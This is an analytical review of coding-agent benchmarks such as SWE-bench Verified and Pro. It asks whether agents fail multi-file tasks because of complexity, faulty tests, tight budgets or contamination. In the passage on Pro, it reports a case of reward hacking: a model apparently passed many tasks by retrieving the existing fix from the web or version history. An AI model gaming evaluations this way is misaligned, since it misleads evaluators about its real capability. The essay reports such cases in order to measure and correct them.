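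Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, give a lower estimate. They read all 500 Verified tasks, looking for mismatches between the issue and the developers' change, such as a change that also fixes other issues. They found mismatches in 14 of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved. Even if every mismatch made its task unfair, 20 unsolved tasks would remain, and poor reasoning about design could explain some of those failures.

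### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The figure of 34 also means that at least 21 of Mehtiyev and Assunção's 55 unsolved tasks had been solved by an agent outside their sample. It is unclear how many of the 12 were among them. A newer model's success on one of the 12 would also be hard to interpret, because the model might remember the developers' fix instead of working out where it belongs. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and the company took this as a sign of contamination.

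Mehtiyev and Assunção suggested that weak reasoning about design might be a limit that larger models would not overcome. Later results make a general limit unlikely. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of Pro, reports that frontier models solve about 99% of its 642 tasks and that at least one of these models solves each task. Pro's fixes are much larger than the 12 in question, but its detailed task descriptions settle some of the design before the agent starts.

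Agents do worse when evaluators judge the design of their code as well as its behaviour. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports two scores for each model, one for solving the task and a stricter one that also counts design preferences and a judge's view of the solution's taste. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score of the four models listed (56.8%) but the lowest strict score (15.9%), while Claude Fable 5 scored 46.5% and 29.1%. Producing working code and choosing a design that reviewers like therefore seem to be partly separate skills, although the stricter score may also penalise sound designs that the judge dislikes.

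## The view that faulty tests and tight budgets explain much of the gap

An agent can fail a task through no fault of its own, because the hidden tests may reject a patch that works or the run may hit a spending limit before the agent finishes. If these things happen more often on large changes, scores will fall as tasks get more complex even if agents cope well with the complexity. Scattered edits and poor design decisions can explain only the failures that are the agent's fault.

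Evaluators tend to blame the agent first when a task fails. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents revive defunct software. Its builders found 28 faults in their own grading material, 27 of which they had initially blamed on the model.

### The tasks that agents still failed on Verified

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports that when OpenAI screened the original SWE-bench tasks to create Verified, reviewers marked 38.3% of them as underspecified and 61.1% as having tests that might reject valid solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI published a review of 138 Verified tasks that o3, one of its 2025 models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

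The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them the tests required particular implementation details, in 26 they checked behaviour that the description never mentioned, and seven had other faults. The 59.4% doesn't apply to Verified as a whole, because tasks with unfair tests are the ones that a good model keeps failing. The 82 tasks are 16% of the full benchmark, but the record score of 80.9% left only about 96 tasks unsolved, so faulty tasks could account for most of the remaining failures.

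Agents sometimes pass faulty tests, so not every task with such tests adds to the gap. The hidden tests for django-14725 require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2's recorded reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django, which helped it with the tests.

OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the developers' new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks, so the effect on scores is unknown.

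The published examples are all tiny fixes: two added lines, seven deleted lines and a small edit to two patterns. Short fixes are plausibly easier to memorise than long ones. On Pro, where the fixes are much longer, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a whole reference patch. Scores may therefore drop from Verified to Pro partly because models can rely less on memorised fixes, although the choice of licences for Pro could also have reduced contamination.

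### Four kinds of fault in Pro

OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and earlier attempts to flag 286 tasks for two closer reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the repository ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter did not flag, so both would miss any faults in them.

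OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds. One is the overly strict test, which enforces an implementation detail that the task does not specify. In the Verified task pylint-4551, the agent must add support for type hints to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A patch that handles type hints correctly but gives the function another name fails as soon as the tests load.

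An underspecified prompt omits a detail that the tests require and a developer could not reasonably infer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives an example from vuls, a security scanner, in which the agent must list the applications on a Mac. If the scanner can't read an application's name, it has to use the name of its folder. Agents returned "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample" because the developers' code removed the ".app" ending. No agent configuration had solved this task. After V2's maintainers added the missing detail to the instructions, all five systems solved it.

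Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested change. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the agent must add a cache. The tests cover only error handling, so a patch can pass even if its cache never stores or returns anything.

A misleading prompt points the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose prompt specifies one space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the prompt fails.

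Low coverage raises scores, while the other three kinds of fault lower them. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers named as the most common issue in 9.4% of the public tasks and the agents named in 4.1%.

### More broken tasks than failures

OpenAI reports that frontier scores on Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 of the 731 tasks and fails 144. It must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks if 200 are broken, or at least 105 if the engineers' count of 249 is right.

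Low coverage explains only part of this. It was the agents' main complaint in about 30 tasks and the engineers' in about 69, which leaves at least 26 or 36 passes on tasks with a different main fault. A strict test rejects only some correct patches, so an agent may pass it by following the project's conventions or by luck. The agent may also have looked up the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 report from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on Pro involved retrieving the existing fix. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor restricted access to the web and version history. Copying a long fix is not much harder than copying a short one, so retrieval can also hide a real effect of complexity.

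The totals do not show how many of the 144 failures were on broken tasks. It could be all of them or none, so the failures that remain at 80.3% are poor evidence about complexity until someone checks the individual tasks.

Such task-by-task results exist for Verified. Aggarwal and Hu's two language models flagged 117 of its 500 tasks as having overly strict tests. The 30 best submissions solved the flagged tasks 31% of the time and the others 88% of the time. The flagged tasks therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds of the failures, though they make up less than a quarter of the benchmark.

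Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu changed the tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen test requirements that the issue did not specify, and accepted the new tests only if they still failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed the original fail-to-pass tests without breaking any existing behaviour. Of these, 61% passed the new tests, which is about 35% of all failures by the 30 submissions.

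In one of these tasks, pylint-4661, the program should keep its data in a folder under `~/.local/share`, according to the issue, but the hidden test checks for the system's cache folder. All 30 submissions failed the original test and passed the looser one. But the looser test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, and nothing in the issue gives a reason to use that location.

The 35% is therefore an upper bound. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks, and in four of them, the patches they inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

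### Tests that accept wrong patches

Weak tests distort scores in the other direction, and researchers had measured this before either of OpenAI's audits. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for tasks that at least one agent had solved. The researchers ran the new tests on both the agents' patches and the developers' fix. Where the results differed, two of them read the code to decide whether the original tests had been inadequate.

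One task required the curve-fitting function in seaborn, a statistical charting library, to handle missing values. The original test used data with missing values in both the x and y lists. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. Its patch passed the original test but failed when only one list had a missing value, which is common in real data.

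Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 36 tasks across Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of 300 tasks. They also repaired the program that reads test results from the logs. These two changes exposed 345 wrong patches that had counted as successes. Most scores changed little, however. On Verified, the leading agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and 11 of the 45 entries changed rank.

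That is probably an underestimate, since Yu and colleagues could find only the faults that GPT-4o's tests exposed. Aggarwal and Hu cite a later project, SWE-ABS, whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions.

Datacurve measured both kinds of error on Pro and on its own benchmark, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations on them three times, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3% and 1.1%.

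The 24% can't hold for every model on the full public set. If the tests rejected 24% of correct patches, an agent that solved every task would score only 76%, which is below the 80.3% in OpenAI's audit. The sample may explain the conflict, because repeated runs on the same 30 tasks use the same faulty tests. The judge may also have approved wrong patches, or the highest-scoring agents may have copied the developers' fix, which passes even the strictest test.

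Datacurve also has an interest in the comparison, since it was presenting DeepSWE as a better benchmark. *Veritas* (2026) reports a less favourable independent check of DeepSWE's graders, in which one hunk at a time was removed from each reference patch. In 36 of the 106 tasks examined, at least one of these incomplete patches still received full marks. This doesn't contradict Datacurve's 0.3%, because agents may rarely submit patches with those gaps. But it suggests that graders for large changes leave parts of the work unchecked, in which case scores on large changes would be too high.

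### Instructions and spending limits

The Pro paper, by Deng and colleagues at Scale AI, reports two comparisons in which scores changed greatly although the required code change stayed the same. In one, removing the added requirements and interface descriptions cut GPT-5's resolve rate from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The repositories, reference patches and hidden tests were identical in both conditions, so the structure of the tasks cannot explain the drop.

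Without the added requirements and interface descriptions, GPT-5's success rate fell by 17.5 percentage points. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions, since an agent without the interface descriptions has to guess the names that the tests will call. But the added text also makes the work easier. In the task about Google Books, it lists the files to change, the rule for when to fall back on Google, and the fields to save. Without these details, an agent has to find the right places to edit and make the design decisions itself. The drop therefore combines unfair grading with additional work, and the experiment can't separate the two. Giving agents the names but not the rest of the requirements would separate them better.

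The other comparison concerns money. Deng and colleagues report one set of results with a limit of two dollars per task and another without it:

| Model | With the two-dollar limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 25.9% | 41.8% |

Both sets used the SWE-agent scaffold and the full task descriptions, but the agents may not have had the same number of turns. The paper gives a limit of 50 turns for its evaluations in general and repeats it for the capped runs. It also describes all the models as the latest versions as of 18 September 2025, yet the uncapped results include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released later. The general description may therefore date from the earlier runs, and the turn limit may have risen along with the budget. The rise in scores is good evidence that tight limits matter, but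 not that the two-dollar cap alone had held scores down.

In the capped runs, GPT-5 submitted no patch in 394 of its 541 failures, which also suggests that tight budgets explain part of the gap. A language model classified most of these failures as tool-use problems, so the budget may not have been the direct cause. Still, a run that ends without a patch reveals little about whether the agent could have made the change.

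A limit of two dollars is also low by current standards. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports average costs of $2.30 to $3 per task for several recent systems, each with a limit of 50 minutes per task. Even that time limit stopped Gemini 3.8 Flash in 78 of its 642 runs, although 65 of those had already produced a passing patch.

Such limits probably affect complex tasks more. An agent that has to read six files and edit four will usually use more money and turns than one that edits a single line, so it will reach a limit more often. Pro's results by number of files come from the capped runs, which makes their decline harder to interpret.

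The limits may also have made private company code look harder than it is. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public set and 15.7% on the commercial set, a gap of 26 points. Deng and colleagues do not say whether the commercial runs had the two-dollar limit, but the models tested resemble those in the capped results. Both lists include GPT-4o and GPT-5 at medium effort, for example, while the uncapped list has neither. If the commercial runs did have the limit, their GPT-5 score should be compared with its capped public score of 25.9%, which shrinks the gap to 10 points.

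The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% has a similar problem. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium effort under the two-dollar limit. The best score without that limit in the same paper was already 43.6%, so about 20 of the 57 points may reflect looser limits and a different choice of model rather than eight months of progress.

### Whether faults grow with the size of the change

Someone who thinks that complexity causes agents to fail can reply that faulty tests are partly a result of complexity. A larger change involves more names, messages and edge cases, so its tests can depend on more of the developers' arbitrary choices. If an agent has a 95% chance of matching the developers on each choice, it will pass a test that checks ten of them only about 60% of the time, even if all its code works. Scores would then fall as changes got larger, and a researcher who compared only sizes and scores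 would conclude that agents struggle with large changes.

None of these audits reports faults by the number of lines or files in the reference patch. OpenAI published totals for each kind of fault, while Yu and colleagues broke down their results by repository. The nearest substitute comes from Aggarwal and Hu, who grouped the Verified tasks by how long OpenAI's reviewers thought a developer would need. The resolve rates are averages over the 30 best submissions, and the figures for all tasks follow from the other columns:

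| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | Flagged as too strict | Resolve rate, all tasks | Resolve rate, flagged | Resolve rate, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 86% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 72% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 38% | 16% | 68% |

Harder tasks have suspect tests more often. The resolve rate falls by 48 points from the quickest group to the slowest across all tasks, but by 25 points among tasks with no flag. Overly strict tests could therefore explain about half of the decline on Verified, but the other half remains when the suspect tasks are removed.

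The split is rough, because only 19 of the slowest tasks had no flag and a long estimate may reflect a subtle bug rather than a large patch. The two models that flagged the tasks may also have been more likely to flag those with longer tests. Sorting the flags by the number of files and hunks in the reference patches would be a better and more direct check of whether large changes have less reliable tests. This would be easy to do, because Aggarwal and Hu have released their data and the reference patches are public.

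The link between size and unfair tests also seems to depend on where the tests come from. SWE-bench and Pro use tests that developers wrote to check one particular change. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as a set of 113 newly written tasks with hand-written graders that check observable behaviour rather than a specific implementation. Its reference solutions average 668 lines, several times as many as Pro's, yet Datacurve found that the graders rejected only 1.1% of correct patches. *Multi-step SWE* grades long tasks with existing conformance material, such as the official tests for the Lua programming language. The agent receives the material that defines the required behaviour, or a reference to it. Large changes can apparently have fair tests if someone designs the tests to be fair.

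*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the repaired version of Pro, is a more direct test because it kept the developers' fixes and changed the instructions and grading. It repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and dropped 89. Most of the repairs were to the grading setup rather than to unfair requirements. On 253 tasks, for example, the grader had run a Go repository's entire test suite, which could exceed the memory or time limit. With a fault like that, a large repository can lower the score without making the agent's work harder.

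The best models achieved their near-perfect scores on the remaining 642 tasks without web access, so fixes of the size found in Pro are no longer a serious obstacle for them when the instructions and tests are sound. The maintainers did not publish scores for the same systems before and after the repairs, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the repairs. The models are also newer and may remember some of the fixes, and the 89 dropped tasks may have included some of the hardest. The clearest evidence that the repairs helped comes from 27 tasks whose instructions the maintainers corrected. Every earlier configuration had failed the same 18 of these tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

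Weaker models still struggle with some of the repaired tasks. The maintainers selected 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 52.9% on these, compared with 87.2% on the full set. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0% on the same 51, so most are solvable and their difficulty for weaker models is probably real. The maintainers do not report whether these tasks have larger or more scattered fixes than the rest.

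## Does success fall as a fix spreads over more files?

In nearly every published comparison, agents have solved a smaller share of tasks when the developers' fix changed more files, but the size of the drop varies widely. In results from early 2025, success fell by about half or more once a fix reached three files, while a stronger agent on SWE-bench Pro a year later lost about ten percentage points. The number of files may not be what causes the drop, because fixes that touch more files usually involve more work of other kinds too.

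### How one changed function can break three other files

The web shop's price function can show how a cross-file dependency makes a patch fail. Suppose a new issue asks for a second argument that tells the function which decimal mark the customer uses. The agent rewrites it correctly:

```python
# prices.py
def parse_price(text, decimal):
    if decimal == ",":
        text = text.replace(".", "").replace(",", ".")
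    else:
        text = text.replace(",", "")
    return float(text)
```

Three other files still use the function in the old way, and all three now fail:

```python
# cart.py
total += parse_price(item.price)

# invoice.py
amount = parse_price(line["amount"])

# catalogue.py
prices = map(parse_price, column)
```

The agent first has to find these files. A search for `parse_price(` finds the cart and the invoice but misses the catalogue, which passes the function to `map` without a bracket after its name. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents made this kind of mistake. They missed files that referred to a function after it had moved, and they wrote new functions without checking the code in other files that those functions depended on.

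*Skip the Compressor* (2026) gives good evidence that finding the right files matters. It tested a model on 300 issues, with different selections of code for each. On the same issue, the model was more likely to produce a fix when the selection included more of the files in the reference patch. Differences in difficulty between issues can't explain this result, because the comparison is within each issue.

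The agent then has to use the new argument consistently. If it writes `"comma"` in the invoice file instead of `","`, Python raises no error, but the function takes the second branch and reads 3,50 as 350. In a similar case from *WideSWE* (2026), an agent handed some work in the Symfony web framework to a new component but let that component's errors through instead of the ones existing callers expected. However, agents seldom change an interface without being asked. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports a rate below 5% in almost all of its tests.

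Updating the callers can spread the change further. The cart code may have the customer's country, but the invoice code may have only a line of text. Whatever calls the invoice code must then pass it the decimal mark, which means editing a fifth file. An agent that stops early can leave the program worse than before. The agents in *Beyond Accuracy* attempted to fix a Closure compiler bug whose fix changes three files, and none edited all three. Their partial fixes caused two new test failures connected with the file they had not edited.

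Finally, the agent has to fit enough of the code into the model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Every file the agent opens uses some of that space. In Deng and colleagues' analysis of failed Pro runs, 171 of Claude Sonnet 4's 533 failures ended without a patch because the context ran out. This happened in only 51 of Claude Opus 4.1's 689 failures and 10 of GPT-5's 541, so the problem depended heavily on the model.

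An agent could catch many of these mistakes by writing a test that reproduces the problem and running it after each edit. But *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) reports that, in most of the programming languages it covers, most agents were less successful at writing such tests when the fix changed several files.

### How small risks add up

The shop needs four correct edits, one to the function and one to each caller. If a task needs *n* edits and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 0.95, the agent completes a four-edit task 81% of the time and a ten-edit task 60% of the time. Scores would therefore fall as fixes spread over more files, even if every edit were equally hard.

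If success fell faster than this baseline, that would mean something else gets worse as fixes spread over more files. Each edit might become harder because the agent loses track of its earlier decisions, or tasks that span many files might have vaguer descriptions and stricter tests.

Success can also fall more slowly than the formula predicts, because edits in the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all tasks are clear and every edit in them succeeds, while the other half are confusing and each edit succeeds 50% of the time. The average success rate on one-edit tasks is then 75%. From that rate, the formula predicts 32% success on four-edit tasks, but the agent would solve all of the clear ones and 6% of the confusing ones, or 53% overall. A slow decline is therefore weak evidence that handling many files is easy.

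### The drop at three files

*SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures. The team, at Amazon Web Services, collected 2,110 tasks from 21 repositories in Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python, and ran three scaffolds on them. Aider and SWE-agent give the model more freedom to choose what to edit, while Agentless takes it through fixed stages of finding the fault, writing a fix and checking it. The table shows some of the results by the number of files in the reference patch. The last column, calculated from the others, compares tasks whose patches cover one or two files with those whose patches cover three or more.

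| Scaffold and model | 1 file (1,085 tasks) | 2 files (417) | 3 files (200) | 4 files (130) | 5+ files (278) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.7% | 13.9% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 54% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 10.6% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 7.2% | 52% |
| Agentless, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.8% | 7.0% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 68% |
| Aider, Mistral Large | 7.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 47% |
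| Aider, Llama 3.3 70B | 8.3% | 6.5% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 79% |

Aider's success falls more slowly than it would if each file were an independent edit with the same chance of being right. Aider solved 17.7% of single-file tasks. If that were its chance of getting each edit right, it would solve only 3% of two-file tasks, but it solved 13.9%. Most of its failures must therefore have causes that affect the whole task, such as misreading the issue or facing an unfair test. Leaving those causes aside, the drop from one file to four is what you would expect if Aider got each additional file right about 73% of the time. However, success does not keep falling at five files and beyond, as it would at that rate.

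Rashid and colleagues caution that the tests may explain part of the drop, because nobody checked by hand whether they require details missing from the issue. The programming language also matters. Aider solved 15.8% of the Java tasks and 12.6% of the JavaScript ones, even though Java fixes changed more files on average (3.6 versus 2.2).

Their other measure of complexity sorts tasks by whether the fix changes functions, classes or both. Aider with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.0% of tasks that changed one function and 9.3% of those that changed both functions and classes. The published totals imply that it solved about 9% of tasks that changed several functions but no classes. Going from one function to several therefore cut success by nearly as much as going from one file to three. Several functions can sit in the same file, so the amount of code to change may matter as much as the number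 of files it is in. (The best results, up to 52%, were on tasks that changed a single class, but there were only 25 of these.)

### A steep decline and a gentle one on the same benchmark

On SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues found that success fell sharply as fixes changed more files, and that the gap between stronger and weaker models widened when a fix changed more than three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still solved more than 10% of the tasks that changed ten or more files, while open models solved almost none. However, the groups with the most files have only about 20 to 30 tasks each, so 10% is two or three tasks. The tight limits on these runs may also have made the decline steeper.

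A later result on the same public tasks shows a much gentler decline. Wong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Confucius Code Agent*, tested a scaffold that researchers at Meta and Harvard had built for large codebases:

| Files edited | Tasks | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 294 | 57.8% |
| 3–4 | 203 | 49.2% |
| 5–6 | 86 | 44.1% |
| 7–10 | 38 | 52.6% |
| 10+ | 18 | 44.4% |

The agent solved 48% of tasks whose fixes touched three or more files, about ten points below its rate for one or two files. A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance. Beyond three files, success doesn't clearly fall further as the number of files grows, but the last two groups are too small to show a decline reliably. The 44.4% for the widest fixes is eight of 18 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. The groups also cover only 639 of the 731 public tasks. If the other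 92 mostly needed changes to many files and the agent failed to finish them, the real decline is steeper.

Both results come from the same benchmark, so most of the difference probably comes from stronger models, a better scaffold or looser limits. Wong and colleagues designed their scaffold to handle long runs. When the conversation nears the limit of the context window, a separate call to the model summarises the goals, decisions, errors and unfinished work. This summary replaces the older messages but not the most recent ones. The agent also keeps notes in files for later use. In the shop example, a note could record that the new argument takes `","` and that the catalogue still needs updating.

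On 100 Pro tasks, these features raised Claude Sonnet 4's resolve rate from 42.0% to 48.6%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from 51.0% to 51.6%. This fits the failure analysis, in which Claude Sonnet 4 ran out of context more often than any other model. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because Wong and colleagues excluded tasks that the agent could not finish without context management. They do not report the effect separately for tasks with many files, so it is uncertain how much of the gentler decline comes from better memory.

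### Passing a multi-file task by editing one file

The `requests` task that Claude 2 solved in one file instead of two was not a rare case. In *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?*, Ganhotra examined the ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified in early 2025. They solved 49% to 55% of all 500 tasks but only 8% to 25% of the 71 in which the developers had changed more than one file. OpenHands solved the most of these 71 tasks, with 18, and Composio's system solved the fewest, with six.

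Of the 71 multi-file tasks, 29 were solved by at least one system. In 20 of those 29, at least one successful system changed only one file. For example, the reference patch for a Django task about email changes five files, but six of the seven systems that passed the tests edited only one of those files, apart from scripts they wrote to reproduce the bug. In a scikit-learn task, four systems passed without editing either of the files that the developers had changed.

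A single-file solution may be just as good as the developers' fix, or it may leave a problem that the tests don't cover. Ganhotra did not have maintainers review the patches, so the analysis can't show which was more common. Either way, many of the successes on "multi-file" tasks did not require the agent to coordinate changes across files. The success rate on tasks that do require this may have been lower than 8% to 25%.

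Sorting tasks by the reference patch therefore makes the comparison less clear, because the wide group contains some tasks that an agent can pass with a narrow fix. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) more carefully compares the number of files in each passing patch with the number in the reference patch. Even when the numbers match, the agent may have changed different files, as in the scikit-learn task.

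### Reading across files without editing

Agents may also do worse on wide tasks because code that spans several files is harder to understand. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (Li, Su and Lyu, 2026) tests understanding separately from editing, using a benchmark called RepoReason. The researchers took tests from seven Python libraries and blanked out an expected value in each. The agent had to work out the missing value by reading the library's code, without editing or running it. In one simple test, two entries are added to an empty cache, and the agent must say how many entries the cache now holds. To prevent models from answering from memory, the researchers changed the inputs and ran the code to get new answers.

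In RepoReason, all the models became less accurate as the relevant code expanded from a single file to the whole repository. The tasks involve no editing and each has one correct value, so missed edits and tests that reject valid patches can't explain the decline. The result is useful evidence that following code across files is itself difficult.

The tasks still differ in subject matter, however. About 40% of the 2,492 tasks come from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model tested, scored 51% on those and between 67% and 83% on each of the other libraries. If SymPy tasks draw on the whole repository more often than the others do, difficult mathematics could account for part of the decline.

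Li and colleagues also examined what made a value hard to work out. They counted the lines of relevant code, the steps the program went through and the independent inputs that determined the answer. For GPT-5.2, only the number of inputs was still associated with accuracy after they controlled for the other two. In one failed task, the agent had to list the paths of at most two links through a network. It reconstructed the network and found its paths, but failed to apply the limit and included paths with three and four links.

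This resembles an agent that updates two callers and misses the third. But the number of inputs correlates only weakly with accuracy (−0.13) and accounts for less than 2% of its variation. Inputs also differ from files, since ten inputs could come from one file.

### More files or more work

Fixes that touch more files are usually longer too, and the published breakdowns do little to separate the two effects. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a set of 1,632 tasks in seven languages from ByteDance, comes closest because it reports results by both measures. Success fell as fixes touched more files and as they got longer. Patches of more than 600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) typically had about half the success rate of patches under 200. But the paper breaks down results by each measure separately, so they can't show whether a 50-line fix in five files is harder than a 50-line fix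 in one.

Patch length is a rough measure of work because, as *Multi-SWT-Bench* points out, a long patch may be repetitive and a short one may deal with subtle behaviour. Renaming a function in 20 files could be easier than correcting the logic in one file.

*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) tries to separate the effect of patch length from that of task difficulty. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent's success rate fell from 81.7% when its own patch changed one to four lines to 41.7% when it changed more than 100. After controlling for how often other systems had solved each task, patch length was no longer significantly associated with success. Long patches may therefore be mainly a sign of a hard task. But if long fixes are harder for every system, this control would also remove the effect of length itself, so the analysis can't show that length is harmless. It also doesn't test the number of files.

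Al-Haque and Johnson's prediction study gave its predictor several features, including the number of source files and whether the fix stayed in one file. None of the three leading features counts files, which suggests that a file count adds little once the size and scatter of the edits are known, at least for the mostly artificial bugs in that study.

Other evidence suggests that finding the files is only part of the problem. *MobileDev-Bench* (Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) contains 407 tasks from mobile apps whose fixes change 12.9 files on average, with a median of five. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved between 3.2% and 4.2% of the tasks when they had to find the files themselves. The models' recall, the share of the correct files they identified, was below 19% and fell steeply as the number of files grew.

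Fakorede and colleagues then supplied the correct files, but the best model still solved only 5.7% of the tasks. Recall rose to 31–55% overall, compared with at least 84% on single-file tasks, so models apparently did not use many of the files they were given. In 41% of the tasks, the fix also has to coordinate different kinds of file, such as program code, build settings and screen layouts.

These scores don't fairly represent what agents can do, because the models ran in an extended version of Agentless. Deng and colleagues had rejected Agentless for Pro because it has difficulty editing several files, and it had one of the steepest declines in SWE-PolyBench. *Multi-SWE-bench* found that an adapted version of Agentless was the best of three scaffolds on single-file tasks in five of seven languages, but OpenHands was usually the best overall. Some of the apparent effect of extra files in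 older results therefore comes from scaffolds that were poorly suited to multi-file fixes.

A table of Pro results by both files and lines would help separate the two explanations, and the public reference patches contain the data to make one. Until someone publishes that analysis, there is stronger evidence that fixes spread over more files are harder than that the number of files causes the difficulty.

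### Whether stronger models lose less

The SWE-PolyBench results give only mixed support to the idea that stronger models handle extra files better. With the same scaffold, Llama 3.3 lost 79% of its success rate on wider fixes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 54%. But Mistral Large, which was about as weak as Llama overall, lost 47%. Llama solved only ten of the tasks with wider fixes and Mistral solved 22, so chance may account for some of the difference.

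Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) offers a more recent comparison. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, so the benchmark's author is also a vendor in the market it measures. Open-source maintainers write the tasks and the grading criteria. Version 2.0, released in October 2026, has reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger. Every model scored lower on it:

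| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 48% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |

The two leading models lost a fifth or less of their scores, while the other six lost between 40% and 60%. Stronger models may handle wide changes better, but the grading also became stricter, which could produce the same pattern.

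FrontierCode graders award points for a list of criteria, but a solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, so the score is not a resolve rate. Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria. The compounding formula applies to these criteria as it does to edits. If the number of blocking criteria per task rose from seven to ten and nothing else changed, a model that meets each one 95% of the time would pass all of them on 60% of tasks instead of 70%. A model that meets each one 90% of the time would fall further, from 48% to 35%.

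By a rough calculation, stricter grading could account for all of Claude Opus 5.5's decline, but probably not all of Gemini 4 Argon's. If failed blocking criteria were the only reason for lost points, and all criteria were equally hard and independent, 43% more of them would lower Claude's score from 54.6% to about 42%. It actually scored 45.5%. The same calculation lowers Gemini's score from 47.5% to about 34%, but it actually scored 26.3%. Something else probably contributed to Gemini's fall, but it need not have been the number of files, because the new version also draws on 55% more repositories and adds security and performance tasks.

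Even a more detailed breakdown could not fully separate the effects of stricter grading and wider fixes, because one of Cognition's new criteria makes the grading stricter and the required fix wider at once. It requires the agent to fix every instance of a bug when the prompt mentions only one. In the shop example, the agent would have to find the catalogue's use of the price function without being told about it.

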